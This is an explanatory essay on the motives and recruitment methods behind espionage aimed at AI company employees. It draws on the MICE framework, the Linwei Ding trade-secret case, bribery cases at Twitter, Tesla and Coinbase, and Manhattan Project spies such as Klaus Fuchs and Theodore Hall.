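# What Could Lead AI Researchers to Spy: Money, Ideology, Coercion and Ego

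## What spies want from AI companies, and how recruitment is described

Human intelligence is the collection of secrets through people rather than through intercepted signals or hacked computers. In the twentieth century its usual targets were diplomats, cipher clerks, weapons scientists and other intelligence officers. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are now targets too. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the former US homeland security official Frank Cilluffo told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would today be looking at the firms behind the most capable models. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI has told its staff that outsiders may offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them, and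 that staff at Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings. One OpenAI training session includes a scenario in which a friendly parent at a playground turns out to be a spy, though nobody has reported this as a real incident.

### What an AI employee can give away

The best-known target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, security researcher Sella Nevo explained that weights are attractive because they embody the computing power, data and methods that the developer has already paid for, and that one estimate put the cost of computing for GPT-4 alone at $78 million. Weights are convenient to defend in one respect, because they form a discrete digital file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers.

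*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code and others fit into a few sentences, but their length has little to do with their value. Experts at the RAND workshop thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method also stays useful for longer than a stolen model, because the thief can apply it to each new model.

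How much a thief gains depends on who the thief is. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, argued in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that stolen AI code is quicker to exploit than a stolen chip design, because the chip still has to be built. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is of little use to anyone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although they could still sell it. The most likely buyer of stolen methods is therefore a state or company that already has a serious AI programme and wants to catch up.

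Employees also know each other and the company's plans, such as what it will train next and whom its executives are about to meet. Randy Watt, a security consultant, told Mint that hostile actors may want personal secrets they can use for blackmail, as well as technical and strategic information. An employee without access to model weights can still tell a recruiter which colleagues have access and which are unhappy, and can introduce them.

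What ordinary employees can see varies by company and has been contentious at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that a typical engineer would struggle to take a model but could much more easily explain how parts of one work.

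This is why people are still worth approaching even where computer security is good. Encryption cannot protect what a researcher remembers, and the harder a network is to break into, the more attractive a person with a badge and a password becomes. The twenty RAND experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. Their ranking is informed opinion from a small group, not a count of thefts, but the reasoning above does not depend on it.

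### The four letters

Asked why people spy, the average case officer (an intelligence officer who finds, recruits and directs agents) would answer with four words: money, ideology, compromise and ego. So writes Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The initials spell MICE. In this vocabulary the "agent" is the person who hands over the secrets, not the officer who receives them. The Conversation's *How ordinary people are convinced to become spies* has a case for each letter:

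- Money, whether from need or greed. In the 1930s John Herbert King, a Foreign Office cipher clerk with a small salary and a mistress to support, sold British secrets to a Soviet recruiter.
- Ideology, meaning a belief or cause. Soviet intelligence recruited Donald Maclean as a Cambridge student in 1934 and told him to drop his open activism and join the British establishment.
- Coercion or compromise, meaning threats or blackmail. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took compromising photographs of John Vassall, a gay man on the British embassy staff in Moscow at a time when Britain punished homosexuality with prison.
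- Ego, which takes in resentment and the wish to feel important or clever. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who thought the bureau had failed to recognise his abilities, spied for Moscow for two decades.

The cases don't fit neatly into the four motives. Hanssen also took about $1.4 million in cash and diamonds, and the KGB paid Vassall well. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, called himself a soldier for freedom but also asked his Western handlers for a general's commission in the US Army and a photograph of himself in American uniform (Petkus, 2010, *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations*). King's recruiter told him that the secrets would help a Dutch bank on the stock market. Intelligence officers call this a false-flag approach, in which the recruiter hides which country or body the information is for.

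Nobody seems to know who came up with MICE. Petkus calls its origin uncertain and cites a claim by Leo Carl, a writer on intelligence, that it began as a KGB acronym. According to The Conversation, the KGB defector Stanislav Levchenko described it in 1988 as an American mnemonic. ChinaFile credits the FBI. Knowing the origin would help show whether the list was meant for recruiting spies or for explaining afterward why people had spied.

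Recruiters did not always put money first. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime service that preceded the CIA, gave its recruiters a page of advice, which Burkett reproduces. It ends with a warning, in capitals, not to try to buy people. Burkett thinks this warning applied much less in the Cold War. OSS officers were mostly appealing to people whose countries were under foreign occupation and who had their own reasons to help. An engineer in San Francisco is not in that position, so the warning is poor evidence that bribery fails in general.

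### The recruitment cycle

Published accounts describe recruitment as a sequence, which Burkett divides into six steps. An officer first spots people who might supply what analysts or policymakers want to know. The officer then assesses whether a person has the position and access to do so, and what might motivate them. Next, the officer develops a relationship with the person and learns more about them. Only then does the officer ask them to spy, which is the recruitment step itself. The fifth step, handling, covers the training, meetings and tasks of a working agent. Finally, the officer passes the agent to a colleague or breaks off contact. Petkus, who draws on a book by the former CIA officer James Olson, lists five stages because he combines developing the relationship and asking the person to spy.

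An intelligence service spots potential recruits based on what it needs, then assesses their access as well as their character. A contented employee with the right knowledge may therefore get more attention than a bitter or indebted one who knows nothing useful. The service starts looking for motives only during assessment and continues through development. In Petkus's table, MICE appears at the moment of persuasion, as a set of tactics for getting someone to commit.

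Spies can sometimes get information without asking anyone to spy. In elicitation, they draw it out through a seemingly innocent conversation with someone who does not realise they are a target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are particularly exposed to this, because people in their field value open discussion and because they may not know which technical details their employer regards as secret. None of the MICE motives explains this kind of leak, since the person never decided to spy.

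### Levers, motives and volunteers

Jonna Mendez, a retired CIA officer, describes MICE in The World's *At the center of most spy scandals, you can usually find one* (2016) as a set of points of leverage, while Burkett's case officers use the same four words for people's reasons to spy. A lever is something an outsider can use to move a person towards spying, whereas a motive is the person's own reason and may exist without any outsider. King's money troubles were a motive, and the Soviet offer was the lever that acted on them. Even coercion can start with the person's own motive. Blackmail needs a blackmailer, but Burkett notes that compromise most often begins when people make a mistake of their own and come to think that only a foreign service can save them from punishment.

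The distinction matters most for volunteers, also called walk-ins, who offer secrets to a foreign service without being approached. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer facing bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to make a single sale for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer there, paid him, made no threats and talked about keeping him safe. By the end of their conversation, Ames had written down the names of nearly every CIA agent in the Soviet Union. He had come for his own reasons, but Cherkashin's handling led him to give away far more than he had planned. Teaching an AI company's staff to recognise suspicious approaches is useful, but it will not catch an employee who makes the first contact.

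### Leaving, taking, reporting and spying

Public discussion of "leaks" from AI companies often runs together four acts with very different moral and legal standing.

Changing jobs is lawful, and AI staff do it often. They take specific knowledge with them as well as general skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that former employees may not recognise that something they remember is proprietary. Taking confidential files to a new employer, however, may not be lawful. Mint reports that Apple and OpenAI are in litigation over claims that poached employees brought such files with them. Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim against an engineer who went to OpenAI. These are allegations in commercial disputes, and none involves a foreign state.

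Whistleblowing means disclosing information to expose wrongdoing or danger. Its mildest form is raising concerns internally, as the OpenAI staff did when they took their security worries to executives and the board to try to make theft harder. US law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. That protection does not cover giving the same documents to a journalist, much less to a foreign government.

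Whether someone is spying for a state depends on who receives the information, which need not be technical. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was found guilty in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. He had passed on private data about users linked to critics of the kingdom.

Where the secrets are commercial, the two American offences that matter most are theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, both created by the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret connected with a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. They must also prove that the defendant meant the secret to benefit someone other than the owner economically, such as a rival firm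 or the thief, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent of one. The maximum prison term is ten years for theft of trade secrets and fifteen for economic espionage.

A benefit to a company that merely happens to be foreign does not meet the second test. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts how the espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, were overturned on this point in August 2026, while his theft convictions stood. Prosecutors do not have to show any of the MICE motives to prove either offence. Someone who steals out of ideological belief and someone who steals out of fear for a relative can be guilty of the same crime, so a verdict is weak evidence of motive.

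### Where the views part

People who think money still works can cite Taylor and Snow (1997). *Cold War Spies* found that money was the primary motive in 55.4 per cent of Cold War espionage cases. Others put belief first, citing Klaus Fuchs, the communist physicist who gave atomic-bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. They expect convictions about openness, national rivalry or the dangers of AI to motivate spies today. Others think governments recruit most effectively by appealing to loyalty to a home country or by putting pressure on relatives who still live there. Some see employees whom a company has slighted as the most likely recruits. Burkett would replace MICE with six principles of influence, known as RASCLS, arguing that a good relationship persuades people more effectively than exploiting a weakness does. Many security specialists think it sensible to limit what any one person can reveal,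 whatever that person's reasons.

People disagree about whether wealth protects researchers from bribery. Valuable shares may make a bribe pointless, or they may only mean that the bribe has to be larger, without removing motives such as debt, greed and resentment. People also disagree about whether strong beliefs would lead a researcher to spy, since someone who thinks their employer is doing harm can resign and say so in public, which Fuchs could not easily have done in wartime.

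Nationality is the most heated question. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* that he is 90% sure Chinese spies are inside both companies. That figure is his own confidence, not a count of known cases. He wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring limits like those in aerospace. But China supplies much of the world's leading AI talent, so limits based on nationality would affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

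The last disagreement is over whether motive is worth studying at all. If a company cannot identify motives in advance, it may do better to focus on restricting access. But access controls cannot remove what researchers already know, and the researchers who need to know the most are also the ones a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit.

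## Why some hold that money still works

Money is the most widely applicable inducement a recruiter has, because almost everyone has a use for it. An appeal to belief works only on people who hold the right beliefs, and coercion requires something to threaten them with. A recruiter can also pay through a salary or a consulting fee, so the recipient never has to think of the money as payment for secrets. Taylor and Snow's Cold War figures support this view. The likely buyers are also rich, and paying an engineer $5 million for the methods behind a leading model might reasonably look like a bargain compared with the cost of training one.

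### Debt, greed and proof of worth

People want money for different reasons. Someone in debt wants to pay it off, and may expect to stop spying once they have. Someone greedy wants to live better than their pay allows, so no single payment satisfies them. Others treat the sum as a measure of their worth, and a large offer can please them even when they don't need the money.

All of these seem to have played a part with the CIA officer Aldrich Ames. His first $50,000 should have cleared his debts, but he kept spying for nine years. By the time the FBI arrested him in 1994, Moscow had paid him about $2.5 million. He had bought a house for $540,000 in cash and drove a Jaguar to work. The KGB also told him it had set aside $2 million for him. He couldn't spend it yet, but he could take it as a sign of how highly his handlers rated him.

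John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was losing money on a bar when he offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967. For about seventeen years he sold material that let the Soviet Union read encrypted Navy messages, and he received more than $1 million. He had little interest in communism, and his Soviet handlers did not require it. He also recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, who earned $332,000 for supplying similar material.

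Both men volunteered, so the Soviets only had to keep paying them and did not have to find their weakness. Both also lived on government salaries, so they are an imperfect guide to people in Silicon Valley.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding is a closer match, because he worked on AI as a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google hired him in 2019 to develop software that helped graphics chips run machine-learning work efficiently. The job gave him access to confidential details of the data centres where Google trains large AI models. Ding had moved from China to California after college, and by 2020 he had a townhouse, a young child and a green card on the way. The Wire China's account of his trial describes him as a mid-level engineer who nevertheless seemed unfulfilled.

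In August 2020 he began exchanging messages with Julian Li, a recruiter in China who found jobs for engineers. Over the next two years Li put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One turned him down for lacking experience developing graphics chips. Another worried that someone used to Google's in-house systems would not adapt well elsewhere.

In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May he first uploaded confidential Google files to a personal cloud account. In June Rongshu formally offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus an annual bonus and company stock. He accepted but stayed at Google. In August Yuan asked him to tell the start-up's software team about Google's internal library of documents. Ding, who still worked at Google, replied that the documents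 were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job.

He spent the following winter in China and began meeting investors for Rongshu. The US Department of Justice alleges that those investors were told he owned 20 per cent of the company's stock. He and Yuan wanted to raise between $5 million and $8 million to build a system for managing thousands of AI chips as one supercomputer. Several large venture capital firms heard the pitch and declined, and one asked for more technical detail. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury in closing arguments that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for such detail.

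Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023. By the end of May he had founded a company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Prosecutors said that he gave a Google vice-president as a reference and set up a false email account in the man's name. MiraclePlus accepted Zhisuan and invested in return for a 7 per cent stake. That November, Ding said on stage in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform of this size. In a company document, Zhisuan proposed to copy and upgrade Google's platform.

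By then he was also looking for customers and partners close to the Chinese state. A state-owned company in Shanghai had offered to invest 10 million yuan in the business on certain conditions. He also applied to a Shanghai talent programme, a state scheme that offers researchers abroad pay, funding or titles to work for the sponsoring country. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* quotes his promise that the company's product would help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure.

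Google did not know about either company. Ding had lent his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while he was in China. In early December 2023 Google noticed a separate batch of uploads and questioned him, but accepted his written assurance that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later someone told the company about his talk in Beijing. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to China on a one-way ticket.

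### The verdict, the acquittal and the sentence

Published figures for how much Ding took vary because they count different things. The first indictment mentions more than 500 files and the second more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. Those 105 made up the "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They covered Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

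Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers said that he had taken notes for his own use and had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that they also argued many of the documents weren't secret, since more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open them. The jury deliberated for about three hours and, on 29 January 2026, convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

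On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, mostly because of timing, leaving only the seven theft convictions. The thefts ran from May 2022 to April 2023, while the evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies came from the autumn of 2023. Prosecutors argued that he could have had the plan from the start, but Chhabria did not think a rational jury could be sure of that. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he added that none of Ding's Chinese colleagues appeared to be affiliated with the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

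Some accounts list 14 convictions or give only the maximum penalties because they date from before the acquittal or the sentencing. On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of about $189,000. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for Ding's conduct. The amount of the fine is unclear, as Mint reports $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

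Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him. Because sanctions are a government decision, they don't undo the acquittal or establish that any of the five received Google's secrets.

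### Salary, ownership or standing

Prosecutors told the jury that Ding was greedy, but his salary from Rongshu is weak evidence for this. It came to about $178,000 a year before the bonus and stock. Google probably paid him at least as much once his shares are counted, so that salary would be a strange reason to risk prison.

Ownership explains more, because the main run of uploads coincided almost exactly with his attempt to build a company in which he had a stake. It began in the month he first spoke to Yuan and ended within days of his leaving Rongshu to start his own company, Zhisuan. MiraclePlus normally pays $300,000 for its 7 per cent, which would value Zhisuan at about $4.3 million. That was a paper value for a company with three staff, but a founder would have hoped for much more.

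Status is harder to separate from ownership, because founding a successful company would have given Ding both. At Google he was one engineer among thousands, and Chinese employers kept turning him down. When a colleague posted a photograph of the Zhisuan team on a train, Ding wrote that such pictures would become historical, like those of Google or Apple. Priedeman told the jury that Ding "wanted more from himself" than his knowledge and experience could get him, which sounds more like ambition than greed.

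His talk of helping China is weaker evidence of his motives. He used it in investor presentations and an application for government support, where almost any applicant would have written something similar. He may have meant it, but an engineer interested only in money would have had the same reason to write it.

The Ding case is strong evidence that money can motivate theft, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to recruit spies. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone, and no intelligence officer appears in the case. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although at sentencing he described it as systematic. A foreign service that wanted to recruit someone like Ding could offer what Rongshu offered, a senior title and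 a share of a company, and to most engineers that would look like an ordinary career move.

### Saudi Arabia and Twitter

Saudi Arabia paid a Twitter employee for access to users' private details. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's partnerships with media and public figures in the Middle East. In London in December 2014, an aide to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman gave him a luxury watch, which he later tried to sell for $42,000. Abouammo soon began looking up the private details of accounts that criticised the Saudi government, including the email address and telephone number behind one of the best known. The aide sent at least $200,000 in two payments to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, the second after Abouammo had left Twitter.

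Prosecutors say the same official also recruited Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep Twitter's systems running. Alzabarah allegedly looked up data on more than 6,000 users in 2015, although his job did not require it. The alleged reward was less direct than Abouammo's. According to the FBI, his private notes showed he hoped for a secure position that would provide for his family. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and has not stood trial.

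Abouammo's lawyers said that the money was for legitimate consulting and the watch was an ordinary gift. In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, money laundering, falsifying records and some counts of fraud, but acquitted him of other fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In December 2024 an appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing. A year later the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether San Francisco was the right place to try the records charge, since Abouammo had created the false invoice at his home in Seattle.

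The Saudi official wanted to identify critics, so he went to an employee who dealt with prominent users and an engineer who could reach the data. Neither man needed to be senior. A state might also find it cheaper to pay someone with broad access in an AI company's support or operations staff than a famous researcher.

### Cases with a known price

In most espionage cases, the amount offered or paid becomes public years later, if at all. In several recent corporate cases, the amount is known because the person approached reported the offer or the victim went to court.

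| Case | Target's job | Offer or payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2014–15 | Media partnerships manager | At least $200,000 and a luxury watch | Gave private user data to a Saudi official; jury convicted him |
| Tesla, 2020 | Employee at the Nevada factory | About $1 million | Refused and reported the offer; the recruiter pleaded guilty |
| Rippling and Deel, 2024–25 | Payroll manager in Dublin | About €5,000 a month, by his account | Admitted passing on information; Deel denies wrongdoing |
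| Coinbase, 2025 | Outsourced customer-support staff | $200 per photographed record, according to a lawsuit | Criminals obtained data on nearly 70,000 customers |

The Tesla offer came from Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian who wanted the employee to put malicious software on the company's network. His group planned to steal data and demand a ransom for it. He first offered $500,000, then $1 million. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and he helped investigators record later meetings.

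Rippling and Deel both sell software for managing staff and payroll. Rippling sued Deel in 2025, claiming that its rival had planted a spy. Keith O'Brien, the Rippling employee accused of spying, said in a sworn statement that Deel's chief executive had recruited him and that he had passed on information about Rippling's customers and plans. Deel has disputed Rippling's account and made its own claims against the company.

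Criminals bribed overseas support contractors for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customers' details, then used them to impersonate the company and trick people out of their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest.

No state has been shown to be behind the last three cases. Kriuchkov's group and the people who bribed Coinbase's contractors were criminals seeking profit, and the Rippling dispute is between two companies. Ding's theft was also commercial, judging by the convictions that still stand, although he hoped to sell to state bodies. Only the payments in the Twitter, Ames and Walker cases came from governments. The commercial and criminal cases still matter for espionage because an employee who will sell to a stranger may not know or care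 who the stranger works for. A government could also buy stolen material from criminals without meeting the employee.

The largest offer in the table, a million dollars, failed, which is a problem for the view that everybody has a price. The Tesla employee who refused it could have used the money, while other people gave up sensitive data for a few hundred or a few thousand. He would have had to trust a criminal group and attack his own employer's network, whereas O'Brien was paid in monthly instalments and mostly looked things up. People who think money works would answer that Kriuchkov chose the wrong man. They could add that the public heard about the offer because the employee refused it, and that one who accepted would have kept quiet.

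### Did these people simply earn too little?

One objection is that the people who took money earned far less than a leading AI researcher, who may own shares worth millions of dollars. This applies most clearly to Coinbase's support contractors, for whom $200 was a lot of money. It also applies to O'Brien, because €5,000 a month would be a large addition to most salaries in Dublin. Ames and Walker earned government salaries, and Walker's business was failing.

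The objection also applies to the Tesla case. The employee there presumably earned much less than an AI researcher too, yet he turned down a sum that would have changed his life, so his refusal isn't evidence that high pay protects people.

The objection is weaker for the Twitter employees. Both had professional jobs in San Francisco, and Abouammo was not obviously poor when he accepted the watch. It is weakest for Ding, who had a Google engineer's salary and shares, owned a home and had just become a permanent resident. He was not as rich as the most sought-after researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic, but he already lived comfortably and seems to have been tempted by the chance to own a company.

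## Why atomic scientists gave secrets to the Soviet Union

During the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Canada secretly built the atomic bomb together in the Manhattan Project. Several people who worked on it gave what they knew to the Soviet Union, then an ally against Germany. They are the strongest evidence that ideology can lead scientists to spy when money would not. Linwei Ding wanted his own company, but Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave away the most, received little more than expenses and believed he was helping to build a better world.

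### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs grew up in Germany, the son of a socialist pastor who later became a Quaker. He joined the Communist Party as a student while the Nazis were rising to power, and went into hiding after the Reichstag fire of 1933. The party told him to go abroad and finish his studies. He earned doctorates at Bristol and Edinburgh, but in 1940 Britain interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to a camp in Canada. After his release, the physicist Rudolf Peierls asked him to help with war work in Birmingham, which turned out to be research for the bomb.

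Fuchs volunteered to spy. Once he learned what the work was for, he contacted Soviet intelligence through another communist. The National Archives' summary of his file at MI5, the British security service, dates his offer to 1942.

Klaus Fuchs gained access to more secrets as he changed jobs. In New York, from December 1943, he worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the form of uranium needed for a bomb. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, where he could read almost anything, including early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. After the war he ran theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. He gave the Soviet Union written details of the diffusion process and the weapons work. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, he repeatedly accepted small sums for expenses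 and once a larger payment, but money was not an important inducement.

Fuchs confessed in January 1950. In the part that lawyers read out in court, he said he had had complete confidence in Soviet policy and had believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. He described keeping his mind in two compartments. In one he could be relaxed and happy with his friends, because he knew the other would step in if he came close to giving himself away. His metaphor for this was "controlled schizophrenia", and it describes how he could be fond of his colleagues while deceiving them for seven years.

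In another part of his confession, in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs describes how his spying grew. He first meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was going on. When they asked for details, he agreed to supply them. At Los Alamos he gave them the principle behind the plutonium bomb's design, which he considered the worst thing he had done. At Harwell he began to hold material back, and he last handed anything over in February or March 1949. By then he disapproved of much of what the Soviet Union was doing. He missed one meeting because he was ill and decided not to go to the next.

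Fuchs's conduct fits his account of his motives, though he was facing prison and had reason to make them sound noble. He stopped spying when he lost confidence in Soviet policy, not when the payments changed. *Fuchs Pleads Guilty*, a newspaper report of the trial, quotes the prosecutor, Attorney General Sir Hartley Shawcross, telling the court that communism explained what Fuchs had done. The judge sentenced Fuchs to fourteen years.

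### Theodore Hall

The Manhattan Project hired Theodore Hall, a Harvard physics student, in January 1944, when he was 18. According to the Kirkus review of *Bombshell*, a book about him, he easily passed a security check although his sympathy for the Soviet Union was obvious. He soon knew some of the most sensitive secrets at Los Alamos.

Hall also volunteered. In late 1944, aged 19, he contacted Soviet intelligence with the help of Saville Sax, his former roommate. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* describes his first meeting with Sergei Kurnakov, a journalist who worked with the Soviet service. Kurnakov asked whether the Americans were developing flying bombs like Germany's, and Hall answered that it was much worse than that.

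The service gave Hall the code name Mlad, meaning "youngster". The Moscow Times' *US Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration* reports that Soviet documents name Mlad and Fuchs as the two agents who told Moscow about the first atomic test, in July 1945, and supplied a rough outline of the bomb. After the war Hall moved to the University of Chicago, where, according to the Nuclear Museum, he passed on information about the hydrogen bomb. No evidence has emerged that he took money. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, and the public learned of him only in the 1990s, when the US government released decoded Soviet cables.

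In a 1997 statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, Hall said he had worried about what an American monopoly of atomic weapons might lead to if a depression followed the war. He had considered one brief meeting with a Soviet agent, just to reveal that the project existed, and had expected "a very limited contact". He did not admit to any specific act of spying.

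Hall made that statement more than fifty years later, when he knew that the Cold War had ended without a nuclear war. A review in the Los Angeles Times (1997) describes him as a communist in 1944, which makes it harder to believe that he was thinking only about the balance of power. The Nation reports that he and Sax worried at Harvard that the Soviet Union was being left out of some new weapon, before Hall knew what it was. He may well have feared a monopoly and also trusted the Soviet Union more than a neutral observer would have.

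Hall and Fuchs both said that they intended to reveal only that the project existed. Aldrich Ames, who spied for money, also planned to make only one sale. People with quite different motives seem to have underestimated how hard it would be to stop.

### Alan Nunn May and David Greenglass

Soviet officers sought out Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Anglo-Canadian team in Montreal. They already knew he was a committed communist and a senior atomic scientist. He had made three visits to the Chicago laboratory that worked on plutonium, and he understood many of the problems of producing it. In 1945 he gave an officer small samples of two kinds of uranium and a written report of what he knew about atomic energy.

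Soviet papers record payments to Nunn May of at least $700 and two bottles of whisky. He admitted receiving money in a whisky bottle but said he couldn't remember how much. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that Soviet officers had made him take the money. It also saw traces of three justifications in his case: that Russia was an ally and deserved help, that scientists had always exchanged ideas freely, and that atomic energy might help a poorer country to industrialise. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year sentence.

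David Greenglass was a 23-year-old machinist and army sergeant with no real scientific training. He made moulds for the explosive lenses that set off the plutonium bomb, but didn't know what they were for until his wife, Ruth, told him. People working for the Soviet consulate in New York had told her as part of a plan to recruit him. Greenglass testified that his sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg, also helped persuade him. He supplied sketches, a description of the bomb and a list of colleagues who might be willing to help.

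Greenglass's case shows that the atomic spies were not all the same type of idealist. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16, so belief played a part, but his recruiters reached him through his family, and he was readier than the others to take cash. The committee puts his payments at $850, including $150 the first time he handed over secret information, and says money may have been a distinct factor. Just before his arrest in 1950, his contacts gave him another $5,000 to flee.

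### How Canadian study groups prepared people to spy

The best evidence of how belief led people to spy comes from Canada. On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a network run by the military attaché, Colonel Zabotin. A Royal Commission (1946) heard 116 witnesses and concluded that all but one of Zabotin's Canadian agents belonged to the Communist Party or sympathised with it. The exception, Emma Woikin, admired the Soviet Union because of what she had read.

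Many of these agents came from study groups in Ottawa, Montreal and Toronto. To outsiders the groups looked like social evenings, music gatherings or discussions of world affairs. A new member might begin by talking about the difference between socialism and communism, then move on to Marx and Lenin and start paying dues. Some paid dues for years without thinking of themselves as members, because they had never signed anything. Members hid their politics from colleagues, partly to protect their careers, and so grew used to a double life. They also came to feel that loyalty to the party meant doing what its senior members asked.

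Meanwhile senior communists were learning about them from reports that members wrote on one another. Party organisers passed the names of suitable candidates to Soviet officers, who checked each one with Moscow. In March 1945 David Gordon Lunan, an army captain who edited a government magazine, received instructions to enlist three scientists. The Commission found no evidence that the scientists' study group had considered spying before then.

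Talk of scientific internationalism made it easier to take the final step of handing over information. Edward Mazerall, an engineer at Canada's National Research Council, disliked the idea of supplying information. He testified that Lunan presented it as scientists "pooling information", and that he asked whether the Soviet side would share its own. As far as he knew, it had shared very little. Mazerall gave Lunan material that he expected the government to declassify within months. He said that refusing would have meant leaving the group.

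Raymond Boyer, a chemist at McGill University, passed secret information to Fred Rose, a communist member of parliament, because he thought it would help international scientific cooperation. The Commission thought him sincere but badly informed, since he had apparently not looked into the existing official exchanges. Boyer was also rich, so an ordinary bribe would probably not have tempted him.

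Kathleen Willsher, who worked in the British High Commissioner's office in Ottawa, may not have known whom she was helping. Rose first asked her for information in 1935, at a meeting of her study group. She struggled with her conscience for a few weeks and then agreed, because she thought a party member should do as she was asked. She understood that the information would help the Canadian party form its policies. If she didn't know whom she was really helping, this worked much like a false-flag approach, except that she trusted the people asking.

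Soviet officers brought up money late and with some care. Mazerall said the slightest suggestion of it would have put him off entirely. Once people had begun to spy, the officers pressed small sums on them, sometimes offering at first to cover expenses, and wanted signed receipts. The Commission thought the payments were meant to corrupt the agents further and the receipts could be used for blackmail. Durnford Smith, another National Research Council scientist, was "very disturbed" when Lunan mentioned payment. Three months later, a Soviet officer noted that Durnford Smith had readily taken $100.

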